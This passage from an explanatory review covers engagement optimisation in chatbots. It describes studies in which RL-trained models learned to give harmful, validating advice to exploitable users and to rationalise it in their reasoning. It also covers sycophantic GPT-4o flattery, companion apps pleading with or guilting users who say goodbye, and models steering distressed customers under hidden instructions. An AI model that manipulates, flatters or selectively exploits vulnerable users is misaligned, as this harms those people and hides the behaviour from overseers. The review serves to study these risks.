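Williams and colleagues simulated all the users in these experiments and specified what the gameable ones would like. The largest model they trained, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2, also learned harmful behaviour, but it is far less capable than current assistants. They describe the action-advice setting as unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful action then had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly.

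The researchers mainly reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users behave like the gameable ones. Some people do reward validation, and many rate an answer before its consequences appear. No user can penalise a lie about a booking tool they can't see. The researchers add that targeting persisted when the background information no longer described gameable users as gullible. They did not repeat the experiment with real people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. However, they cite a related user study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found that training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating them in lower-stakes tasks.

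These replies make it plausible that gameable users exist, but the model must also identify them to target them. That could be hard if it depended on detecting a general trait. The depression classifier that Sehgal and colleagues tested on real ChatGPT histories had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, far below 82. But a person who asks for a reason to start drinking again has revealed what answer they want, so the model can give it without a diagnosis. The danger is therefore greatest when the request itself reveals which harmful answer would please the user.

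*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) later reproduced selective exploitation under easier conditions. The study trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on therapy talk, action advice and political questions. Half of the simulated users were gameable, so the study did not test whether models can find a 2% minority. In the action-advice setting, the only clue to whether a user was gameable was how much their message sought validation. One trained model told an aspiring fashion model who was considering smoking to stay thin that "you'd be a fool not to try". A new parent who asked about smoking to cope with stress, but was worried about second-hand smoke, got suggestions for healthier ways to relax.

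The researchers measured exploitation as how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users. Larger models tended to exploit gameable users less in therapy talk, where the rank correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84 (−1 would mean that exploitation fell with every increase in size). But larger models tended to exploit them more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

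To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made action advice more like therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the clear link between model size and exploitation. The correlation came close to the negative value found in therapy talk only when the prompt also described the user as vulnerable and the user's writing style no longer hinted at it. Larger models thus seem better both at heeding an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable and at exploiting hints of vulnerability in how the person writes. Users of a general assistant are more likely to give such hints than to say outright that they are vulnerable.

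The training method may also affect how much a model learns to exploit users. In each round, Williams and colleagues' procedure chose the 10 best and 10 worst of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful answer could enter training if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to each prompt, which mostly reinforces answers the model already tends to give. Earlier safety training gave some protection under this method. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users in therapy conversations about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation.

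Most of the seven safety benchmarks in the study failed to predict which models would later exploit users. The main exception was a sycophancy test, but it was strongly predictive only for action advice. The models' behaviour before training did not reliably predict exploitation either. A developer therefore has to test the model again after training, with the kinds of users it may have learned to treat differently.

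Rewarding models for something other than approval can also cause related problems. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training two small Qwen3 models only to change another party's beliefs. Their use of misaligned strategies, a category that can include coercion and exploiting weaknesses, rose by more than 25%, and they made up facts more than four times as often. This experiment supports the general worry about rewarding models for influencing people, but it doesn't show that the models chose vulnerable targets.

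### How Meta trained characters for engagement

Companies have practical reasons to use short-term signals, such as a thumbs up or another message, which arrive within minutes. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to support well-being, observes that longer-term outcomes are hard to turn into frequent training signals and that companies rarely measure them.

The most detailed public account of such training comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement. Starting from Llama 3.1, they developed 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight that reached users between then and April 2025.

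They could not train directly on engagement, because it is a statistic about what many people do over several days, and a single answer has no engagement score. They therefore trained reward models, which estimate how good one answer is. The main one learned from trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers and ranked them by how engaging they were. It gives each answer a score, r, and its training minimises

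loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the character's instructions and the conversation so far, y₁ is the answer the annotator preferred, y₂ is the other answer, and σ converts the difference between their scores into a probability, as it did for the probes. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, it is about 1.31. Training reduces this loss, which pushes the scores towards the annotators' order.

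A second set of models predicted what real users would do after an answer. One of them, p(continue), estimates the probability that the user will carry on the conversation within ten minutes. Its loss is

loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

where s is 1 if the user continues and 0 if not. A prediction of 80% gives a loss of 0.22 if the person continues and 1.61 if they don't.

Nie and colleagues used these signals in different ways.

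| Signal | Where it came from | How they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score | Annotators' rankings | As the reward in reinforcement learning, and to select training answers |
| p(continue) and p(thumb up) | Real users' behaviour | To help select training answers |
| Predictions of "love" reactions, thumbs down and written feedback | Real users' behaviour | In experiments, but not in the final method |
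| Engagement breadth and depth | Seven-day A/B tests | To judge each new version |

To select training answers, the researchers had models write several replies to a real user's message, scored them, and kept the best one if it passed a threshold. They then trained the next model to imitate the kept replies. The prediction that a user would continue therefore influenced the model by affecting which replies it learned to imitate. But the prediction was not the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model can discover new ways to raise a score.

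The researchers had good reasons for this restraint. People often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or saying goodnight, so a model trained to maximise thumbs up would learn to flatter. Thumbs-up rates also varied with the subject, so a prediction model could score well by recognising a romantic roleplay instead of judging the quality of the answer. Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user behaviour were unsuitable as direct rewards and that using them safely in reinforcement learning remained an open problem.

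Relying on annotators also makes some forms of targeting harder. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. An annotator who reads a conversation about drinking may also notice a harmful reply that the drinker would have welcomed. But Meta's annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, not by how much good they would do the user.

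### What Meta's tests measured

For each A/B test, Meta typically gave 10% of traffic the new model and another 10% the current one. It measured breadth, the average share of the test's time periods in which a user was active, and depth, the average engagement among people who used the product at all. Seven of the eight models released after launch improved on the version before them, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the gains came from changes unrelated to flattery, such as adding pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%.

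The exception was version 12, which barely changed breadth and reduced depth by 2.9%. The reward model trained on user traffic had rated its answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but the one trained on internal conversations had done so only 43.7% of the time. Training had raised the new model's scores on one reward model without making it more engaging. The researchers afterwards aimed to keep such rates below 65%. This rule protects the engagement figures from a faulty reward, but it wouldn't detect a version that raised engagement by harming people.

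Nie and colleagues also used safety classifiers and adversarial testing, and tracked unnecessary refusals, broken character instructions, repetitive phrases and tone. They did not report any measure of users' well-being, such as loneliness, sleep or dependence, or separate results for vulnerable people. Some of their measures are hard to interpret in terms of well-being. For example, the share of replies with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%, which could mean less pointless moralising or fewer warnings that users needed.

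The averages also don't show how the extra use was distributed. If everyone started with the same amount of use, a 19.4% rise in depth could mean that each person used the characters 19.4% more, or that 98% of people didn't change their use and the other 2% used the characters almost 11 times as much. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities, which have very different implications for dependence.

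The paper shows that Meta trained models to be engaging, chose between them partly by their effect on engagement, and published no measurements that would have revealed targeting. It does not show that the models targeted anyone, but they had access to the conversation history, which can contain the cues needed for targeting.

### Choosing models by predicted return

A company that chooses between finished models by engagement can A/B test only some of them, because each test takes about a week and uses up traffic. Meta has therefore developed a way to predict the results. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier on logged conversations with a deployed assistant to predict whether the user would start a new session within six hours. They have each candidate model answer a fixed set of prompts, score its answers with the classifier,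 and combine the result with other information about the model to predict its effect on engagement.

They compared predictions with results for 489 pairings of a candidate and the current version, from 27 experiments. The main test covered 113 pairings from eight experiments that ran after the method was fixed. The combined prediction reached an F1 score of 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the classifier's score alone, and never predicted a significant rise where the experiment found a significant fall, or the reverse. Its F1 score fell to 66.7% when the candidate and the current version belonged to the same capability tier. Most real decisions involve such pairings, because Meta uses the predictions to decide which training checkpoints to test and which system prompts to promote.

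Randomised tests and human review still determine what Meta launches, and the classifier is not used as a reward. But its predictions let Meta consider many more candidate models, and picking the best of a hundred for engagement selects more strongly for engagement than picking the best of three. If one candidate happened to exploit a few users, as in the example where the average rose by 0.006, the resulting engagement would count in its favour.

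Li and colleagues acknowledge that "the optimization target is not user welfare", and that a user may return within six hours whether or not the assistant helped. If Alice comes back four hours after asking about her fever, she may have found the advice useful, or she may be anxious and unable to stop asking. Either way, the classifier is trained to count her return as a success. They also make no claims about particular groups of users, and warn that the method could discard a model that helps a minority of users without changing average engagement.

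### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The pressure to win users' approval and the pressure to keep them returning both shaped the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the training reward, and it chose which version to release based partly on how likely people were to return.

According to OpenAI, the new reward and the other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI also found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that they generally did.

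The other main account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them down by their scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of the finalists, a version that staff called HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it each day.

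OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. According to a member of the team, the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. In its own account, OpenAI confirms that some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but adds that they had not explicitly identified sycophancy. The company had no test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between good results from users and the misgivings of a few employees. It chose the results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

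The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery, and on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That didn't fully solve the problem. The previous version, called GG internally, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the sycophantic versions.

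The two accounts also differ on the cause. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, while the employees said training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Both explanations could be true, since extra weight on users' ratings could have weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. Outsiders can't determine the cause. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of what it had changed in response.

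HH flattered users in general, so the update isn't evidence of targeting. Its broad effect is probably why it lasted only a few days. Many of those who complained were not vulnerable, and could find it funny or irritating when ChatGPT said a café serving soggy cereal had potential. But the same flattery was much more dangerous for some people. Georgetown Law describes a reported case in which a user said they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. If the model had flattered only people like this, far fewer users would have been able to notice and object.

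Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. These reports don't establish that flattery caused the crises, and HH was available too briefly to explain many of them. But they show why a company can't judge such a model by its effect on the average user.

OpenAI has since changed how it tests models for sycophancy, but it still aimed to keep people coming back to the product. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo listing a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

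### What makes the optimisation hidden

Engagement optimisation is hidden, as the term is used here, when the company doesn't tell users what objective shaped the model's answers. The model doesn't have to state an intention to exploit anyone, or even represent one internally, so the optimisation can also be hidden from the developer's staff.

Companies vary in how much they disclose. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention and cares more about whether they have done what they came to do. It also said that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Users still can't tell from this whether a particular reply is warm because warmth helps them or because warm replies brought earlier users back. Meta's papers are public too, though few people who chat with a character on Instagram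 will have read them.

A company can also hide a goal by writing it into an assistant's instructions, which customers don't see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told 15 models to steer simulated customers towards an option the model would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen did so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used the customer's distress or lack of money as an argument. One told an airline customer who was short of money to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund "considering how tight things are right now". Without the instruction, it had recommended the refund all 20 times.

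Training can lead a model to target vulnerable users without any written instruction that an investigator could find. Each update makes some answers more likely after some kinds of message, and thousands of updates can produce a model that encourages people who sound insecure, without any decision to exploit them. This makes the targeting harder to find than open manipulation, such as a companion chatbot pleading with users not to leave.

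Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that it exploits vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues let their therapy-talk model reason privately before it answered, which it had not done during training. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

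## How companion chatbots keep attached users talking

When a chatbot pleads with someone to stay, the manipulation is visible in the conversation, so researchers can count how often it happens. They have mostly studied companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai, which offer friendship, romance or roleplay with an AI character. These apps earn revenue from subscriptions, purchases or advertisements, so they benefit when people keep talking. Many users are attached to their companions. The marketing researcher Julian De Freitas found in earlier work that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with theirs, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

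### The goodbye as a signal

Suppose Alice talks to a companion app every night of her sick leave, and around midnight she types that she should get some sleep. People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a friend, instead of just closing the app. The system recognises the goodbye and either accepts it or replies in a way that makes her feel guilty, curious or needed.

Very simple software can recognise a goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched three sets of real conversations for 60 common farewell expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". It found at least one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in the two newer datasets. More than half of the longest conversations contained one, partly because a longer conversation has more places for such a phrase to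 occur.

In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), a podcast about companion apps, De Freitas says he studies goodbyes because a user who says goodbye has stated that they want to leave, whereas a long conversation may only mean that the user is enjoying it.

### How often apps try to keep the user

De Freitas and two colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells", although none were typed by real users.

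| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The main figure in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 37.4%, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would lower it to 31%. Madhyamam's *AI companion apps use emotional manipulation to keep users engaged* gives an older figure of 43%, and the paper's discussion still has "nearly half". De Freitas (2026) says "over one-third" in a webinar summary of the paper, which fits the newer figure.

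The researchers counted both "You're leaving already?" and a character grabbing the user by the arm as manipulation. People often say the first to their guests, so the 37.4% includes replies that range from ordinary politeness to threats.

A chatbot can also let the user go while staying in character. In one scene from *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, a user tells a bartender called Jordan that they are done talking and don't want to be persuaded to stay. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, playing Jordan, closes the tab and tells the user to get home safe.

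### What the replies do to people

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments on American adults. The abstract gives a total of 3,300 participants, though the samples add up to 3,458. In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. Each person said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

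In another experiment, 1,137 people read a two-line exchange ending in one of these replies, imagined they were using the app, and rated how much they would want to quit it. The table shows these results alongside the share of manipulative replies in the audit that used each tactic.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to quit (0–100) |
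|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "No, you're not going" (grabs the user's arm) | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral reply did. The claim that manipulation raises activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times is based on the number of messages people sent after the curiosity hook, "one more thing". The average was nearly 16 times the average after the neutral reply, so the paper seems to count only the increase. The hook kept people in the chat for only about 80 seconds longer.

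Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied at least once after the manipulative message, and in about three-quarters of them the participant said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who reassured the pleading chatbot that it had "been more than enough". A company that measures engagement by counting messages would count all of these.

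Curiosity explains much of the hook's effect. In another experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hook rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for those who received a neutral reply. Both groups rated their enjoyment at about 57. The evidence that anger keeps people talking is weaker. In the first experiment, people who reported more anger wrote more messages and words but didn't stay longer, which is consistent with sending quick retorts such as "Are you threatening me?" But they rated their feelings after the chat, so the argument itself may have made them angry.

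Only three of the five tactics significantly increased users' wish to quit. The curiosity hook, which kept people talking longest, did not, so a company using it would gain the most activity with no obvious downside. In the podcast, De Freitas says that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. According to the webinar summary, curiosity has less effect on those who do notice.

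The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on attachment, or on knowing anything about the user except that they are leaving. But nobody in the experiments had a relationship with Jessie, which limits what they show about attached users. Guilt played no detectable part in keeping strangers talking, but it might matter much more to someone who has confided in the same character every night for a year.

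### When the user is attached

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romance with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Six of the 16 had ended the relationship. One had decided to delete the app after her exams, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged back in several years later for the study, it told her it had missed her.

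Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interfaces that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" for the product's benefit. An early example is the button that makes people decline a discount by clicking "No, I like paying full price". A companion chatbot can apply the same pressure throughout a relationship. When one student said he was tired of studying, his chatbot said it wondered if he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to the chatbot's supposed fear.

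Some of the pressure led directly to payment. One woman's companion would act angry and block her during arguments, and she had to win it back. The arguments quickly used up her daily allowance of free messages, so she had to pay to make peace. Another woman received notifications while visiting her real boyfriend, including one that asked why she was "with a person and not me right now".

In the most extreme case, a Character.AI companion criticised a user's clothes, called her an idiot and threatened to kill itself if she left. The threat frightened her even though she knew the companion was not a real person, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

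These accounts can't show how common such behaviour is. The sample is small, some participants had already posted about their relationships online, and they chose which chats to share. Several participants also valued their companions. A user with autism felt that his companion understood him better than his family did and thought it well worth $40. Even the companion that said it had missed its user had once encouraged her to go out and meet people, though it added that she would always have it.

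### Romance and long conversations

Larger datasets might show whether affection really keeps people talking. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose chats showed delusional thinking. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, a general assistant rather than a companion app. They had another language model label the messages, then tested whether certain kinds predicted how much of the conversation was still to come:

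log R = β₀ + β₁C + β₂f + ε

R is the number of messages remaining, C is 1 if the message has the label and 0 if it doesn't, f is the fraction of the conversation already completed, and ε is the error. The ratio e^β₁ compares how many messages remain after labelled and unlabelled messages at the same relative point in a conversation. For messages expressing romantic interest, the ratio was above 2, so the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after messages without that label.

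It is tempting to conclude that romance doubled the length of these conversations, but the calculation can't show that. If a conversation has L messages in total, the number remaining is

R = (1 − f) × L

When two messages are the same fraction of the way through their conversations, the one with twice as many messages after it also has about twice as many before it. Halfway through a conversation, 200 messages remain if the total is 400 and 50 remain if it is 100, regardless of the content of the message at that point. The result therefore means that romantic messages tend to occur in longer conversations. If people only became romantic after a hundred messages, the regression would show the same pattern even if romance had no effect on when they stopped.

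Users' feelings could also explain why romantic conversations run longer, since someone already in love with a chatbot will probably both say so and talk to it for longer. Moore and colleagues counted romantic messages from users as well as from chatbots, and their regression did not adjust for differences between people. They acknowledge that relational themes could either promote heavy use or result from it, but they write in their conclusion that these themes "promoted" very long conversations.

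The logs are better evidence that the chatbots returned users' affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. To find out whether such replies prolong conversations, researchers would have to vary them at random, as De Freitas and colleagues did with goodbyes. That would be hard to do ethically with people who are losing touch with reality.

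### When a follow-up question is care

The concern so far has been that chatbots try too hard to keep users talking. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, raise nearly the opposite concern about how chatbots treat vulnerable users. They analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, sorting users' messages into five categories, such as distress about an event or distress from within, and chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, validation and follow-up questions.

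They then estimated each system's policy, or how likely it was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would best explain it. The results were close to a simple count of how often each kind of reply followed each kind of message, and the researchers stress that the method can't recover what a company trained its model to do.

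GPT-4.1 mostly gave distressed users advice, Replika asked them questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response. The researchers could follow only GPT-4.1 over time, in weekly conversations with 110 people. Over four weeks, its probability of answering inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. It set boundaries, disagreed or referred users elsewhere more often, but few of these replies challenged what the user had said.

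Chu and colleagues conclude that no platform kept engagement steady where users were most vulnerable. They use "engagement" to mean working through a user's distress with them, rather than time spent in an app. Their conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they have no data over time for the two companion apps. In an exploratory comparison, Replika asked more questions about inner distress when users had more depression, anxiety and loneliness, while GPT-4.1 asked such users fewer questions about distressing events.

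In this study, a follow-up question counts as a sign of care, but Chen and Hiniker treat a constant stream of them as "endless coaxing". One of their participants told his companion that he felt down, and he felt better after talking about it. The companion then asked him to say more about how he was feeling now. That question alone doesn't show whether the product was built to prolong the conversation, since a good friend might ask it too.

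Counting a chatbot's questions can't separate support from manipulation. A company that trained its chatbot to ask fewer questions might make it less likely to keep users from leaving, but also less helpful to someone in distress. The user's wishes are a better guide. If Alice says she feels awful, a question helps her continue, but the same question keeps her from sleep if she has just said goodnight. A chatbot should not always let a goodbye end the conversation, because someone who has mentioned suicide may need a reply that keeps them talking until help arrives.

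### Design, training or imitation

None of these studies establishes why chatbots encourage users to keep talking. Companies could have instructed them to, training could have rewarded it, or the models could be imitating how people talk. De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. Chen and Hiniker say companions are designed to retain users, but their evidence is mainly what the chatbots wrote.

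The known evidence of deliberate design is less direct than an instruction to delay departing users, or a record of a test in which a company chose the clingier version, which would be clear proof. Still, somebody had to build the message limit that made arguments expensive and the system that sent phone notifications, even if nobody planned the words. Flourish used none of these tactics, so a companion app can avoid them. But Flourish also differs from the other apps in its purpose and characters, so its example doesn't show that the profit motive causes the tactics. Chai, which carries advertisements, used them at less than half the rate of Replika, which had no advertisements.

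Training could also be the cause. Meta selected training replies for its characters partly by how likely users were to continue the conversation, and a curiosity hook such as "one more thing" would probably score well on that measure. But if apps had optimised heavily for messages after a goodbye, the curiosity hook should be common because it is the most effective tactic, yet it made up only 16% of manipulative replies in the audit. Pleading was more common, although it produced the fewest extra messages and made many people want to quit. This is only weak evidence against heavy optimisation, because attached users may respond to pleading more than strangers do, and a company may reward something else, such as returning the next day.

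Imitation explains the mix of tactics better. Language models learn from novels, scripts and chats in which friends protest when someone leaves and jealous lovers beg. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book, so the model may have been playing the part faithfully. But imitation doesn't easily explain why PolyBuzz's rate was more than four times Chai's, unless their characters differ a great deal.

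Someone with access to the systems could separate these causes by sending the same goodbyes to several versions of one app. If the pleading stopped without the company's instructions, those instructions would be the cause. If it appeared only after a round of training on users' behaviour, the cause would be that training. If it depended on which character the chatbot was playing, imitation would be the most likely cause. The causes could also combine, as when a model learns pleading from fiction and training then reinforces it because it keeps users talking.

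The cause determines what a company would have to fix, but it makes little difference to the person trying to leave. It also matters less to the company's responsibility over time, because a company whose chatbot still pleads with people who want to leave has had ample opportunity to find out. De Freitas and colleagues published their audit in 2025, and any company they named can repeat it with a list of goodbyes and a few hundred test conversations.

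## Inferences used for advertising and persuasion

A companion app earns more when attached users keep talking. OpenAI can also earn money from what people talk about, because it has sold advertisements in ChatGPT since February 2026. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. These advertisers can benefit from an inference about Alice without learning it, because they pay OpenAI to find people who are likely to respond, and OpenAI's software makes the inference.

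### How an advertisement reaches a ChatGPT user

Suppose Alice uses the free plan in the United States and asks for dinners she can cook in ten minutes. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* explains the process to advertisers, and it works roughly like this:

1. A meal-kit company writes an advertisement and adds "context hints", which describe the conversations it would suit.
2. Alice sends her message. As Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a custom language model interprets what she wants from several turns of the conversation, so it can use more than her last question.
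3. The system estimates how relevant each eligible advertisement is and what result it is likely to produce.
4. The advertisements compete in an auction.
5. The winner appears below ChatGPT's answer, with a label. OpenAI says that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers.

OpenAI calls the auction relevance-weighted and second-price. In the usual version of this design, the system multiplies each company's maximum bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay in first place. If the meal-kit company bids $3 a click and has a relevance of 0.9, its weighted bid is $2.70. If a seller of energy supplements bids $5 and has a relevance of 0.4, its weighted bid is $2.00. The meal-kit company wins and pays $2.00/0.9, or about $2.22, if Alice clicks. But if the system inferred that Alice was often tired and raised the supplement's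 relevance to 0.6, the seller's weighted bid would be $3.00 and Alice would see the supplement ad instead.

Advertisers can also upload lists of people they want to reach. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that a list can contain email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers. OpenAI matches these to ChatGPT accounts and usually deletes the file within 24 hours. The advertiser can show a campaign only to the matched people, hide it from them, or multiply its bid for them by 0.1 to 10. If the supplement seller had Alice's email address and doubled its bid for past customers, its total would be 4.0 even without the inference about tiredness.

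OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can target a list or adjust bids for it. This makes it hard to single out one person, but the people on a list can still share a sensitive trait, as most customers of a glucose monitor company would. OpenAI has rules on what data advertisers may use, but it can't tell from an email address why the address is on a list.

### When past chats and memory affect the choice

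Published accounts differ on whether ChatGPT uses past conversations to choose ads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that it uses only the current topic, rough location and device type until the user opts in to more. But OpenAI had said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), at the American launch, that it matched ads to the current topic, past chats and earlier interactions with ads.

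Both accounts are probably right, but about different regions. OpenAI's user help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, states that personalised advertisements are not initially available in the European Economic Area (EEA) or Switzerland. *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries* (Kitson, 2026) reported the European launch 11 days before Pogorelec wrote, and 31 is also the number of countries in the EEA and Switzerland combined. The table follows OpenAI's help page as it stood in October 2026.

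| User and settings | What can influence the choice of advertisement |
|---|---|
| Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu plan | No advertisements |
| Account that OpenAI identifies as under 18, or any temporary chat | No advertisements |
| Free plan with the ads-free option, which lowers usage limits | No advertisements |
| Free or Go plan in the EEA or Switzerland | The current chat, general location and language |
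| Free or Go plan elsewhere, personalisation off | The same |
| Free or Go plan elsewhere, personalisation on, "past chats and memory" off | The above, plus how the user has responded to advertisements |
| Free or Go plan elsewhere, both settings on | All of the above, plus past chats and memory |

OpenAI doesn't say whether personalisation is on by default outside Europe. It may well be, because OpenAI tells users they can turn it off at any time, and its picture of the settings shows both switches on.

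Memory might still affect ads indirectly when only the second switch is off. With personalisation on, OpenAI counts ChatGPT's personalised replies as part of the current chat. If ChatGPT remembers Alice's fevers and suggests soup, the advertising system could use the word "soup" unless OpenAI filters such replies.

Neither OpenAI's page for users nor its page on uploaded lists explains whether Americans who turn personalisation off also stop being targeted through those lists. OpenAI advises against using the lists in the EEA and Switzerland while personalisation is unavailable there, which suggests that it regards them as a form of personalisation.

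### What advertisers can see and what they can work out

Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views, clicks and purchases. OpenAI says they never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address. They see any messages a user sends them through an advertisement.

A click can reveal more than these reports do. An advertiser can add a tag to the ad's link to identify the campaign. If Alice clicks an ad from a campaign aimed at conversations about tiredness, the advertiser can guess that she was having one. If she then orders something, it can attach the guess to her name. The guess is uncertain because hints only guide the matching. If a campaign were limited to an uploaded list, the advertiser would know that anyone who clicked was almost certainly on the list.

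OpenAI can also receive information from advertisers' sites. *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026) examined the tracking code that advertisers install on those sites. Buchodi, a pseudonymous researcher, found that the code could send OpenAI the page's address and a cookie linked to the visitor's ChatGPT account. One of the addresses OpenAI received named a medical condition. Buchodi observed this only in Chrome on Android, and only about one in five ChatGPT sessions produced the token that links the cookie to an account. The measurements show that OpenAI collects this information, but not that it uses it to choose advertisements. OpenAI's cookie policy lists the cookie under analytics.

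Chatbots may reveal conversations to outside companies. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) sent a sensitive prompt to 20 popular chatbots and recorded the resulting network traffic. Fifteen of the chatbots sent the conversation's address or identifier to outside advertising, analytics or social media services. Three sent readable text from the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, which lets website owners replay a visitor's session.

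### Outside tests of ChatGPT's advertising

The technology news site 404 Media tested the system by buying advertisements. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, describes two that began "ChatGPT isn't private. OpenAI hires humans to read users' chats." Both linked to the site's report on contractors who read people's prompts. The context hint specified users discussing privacy, ChatGPT's privacy or current technology.

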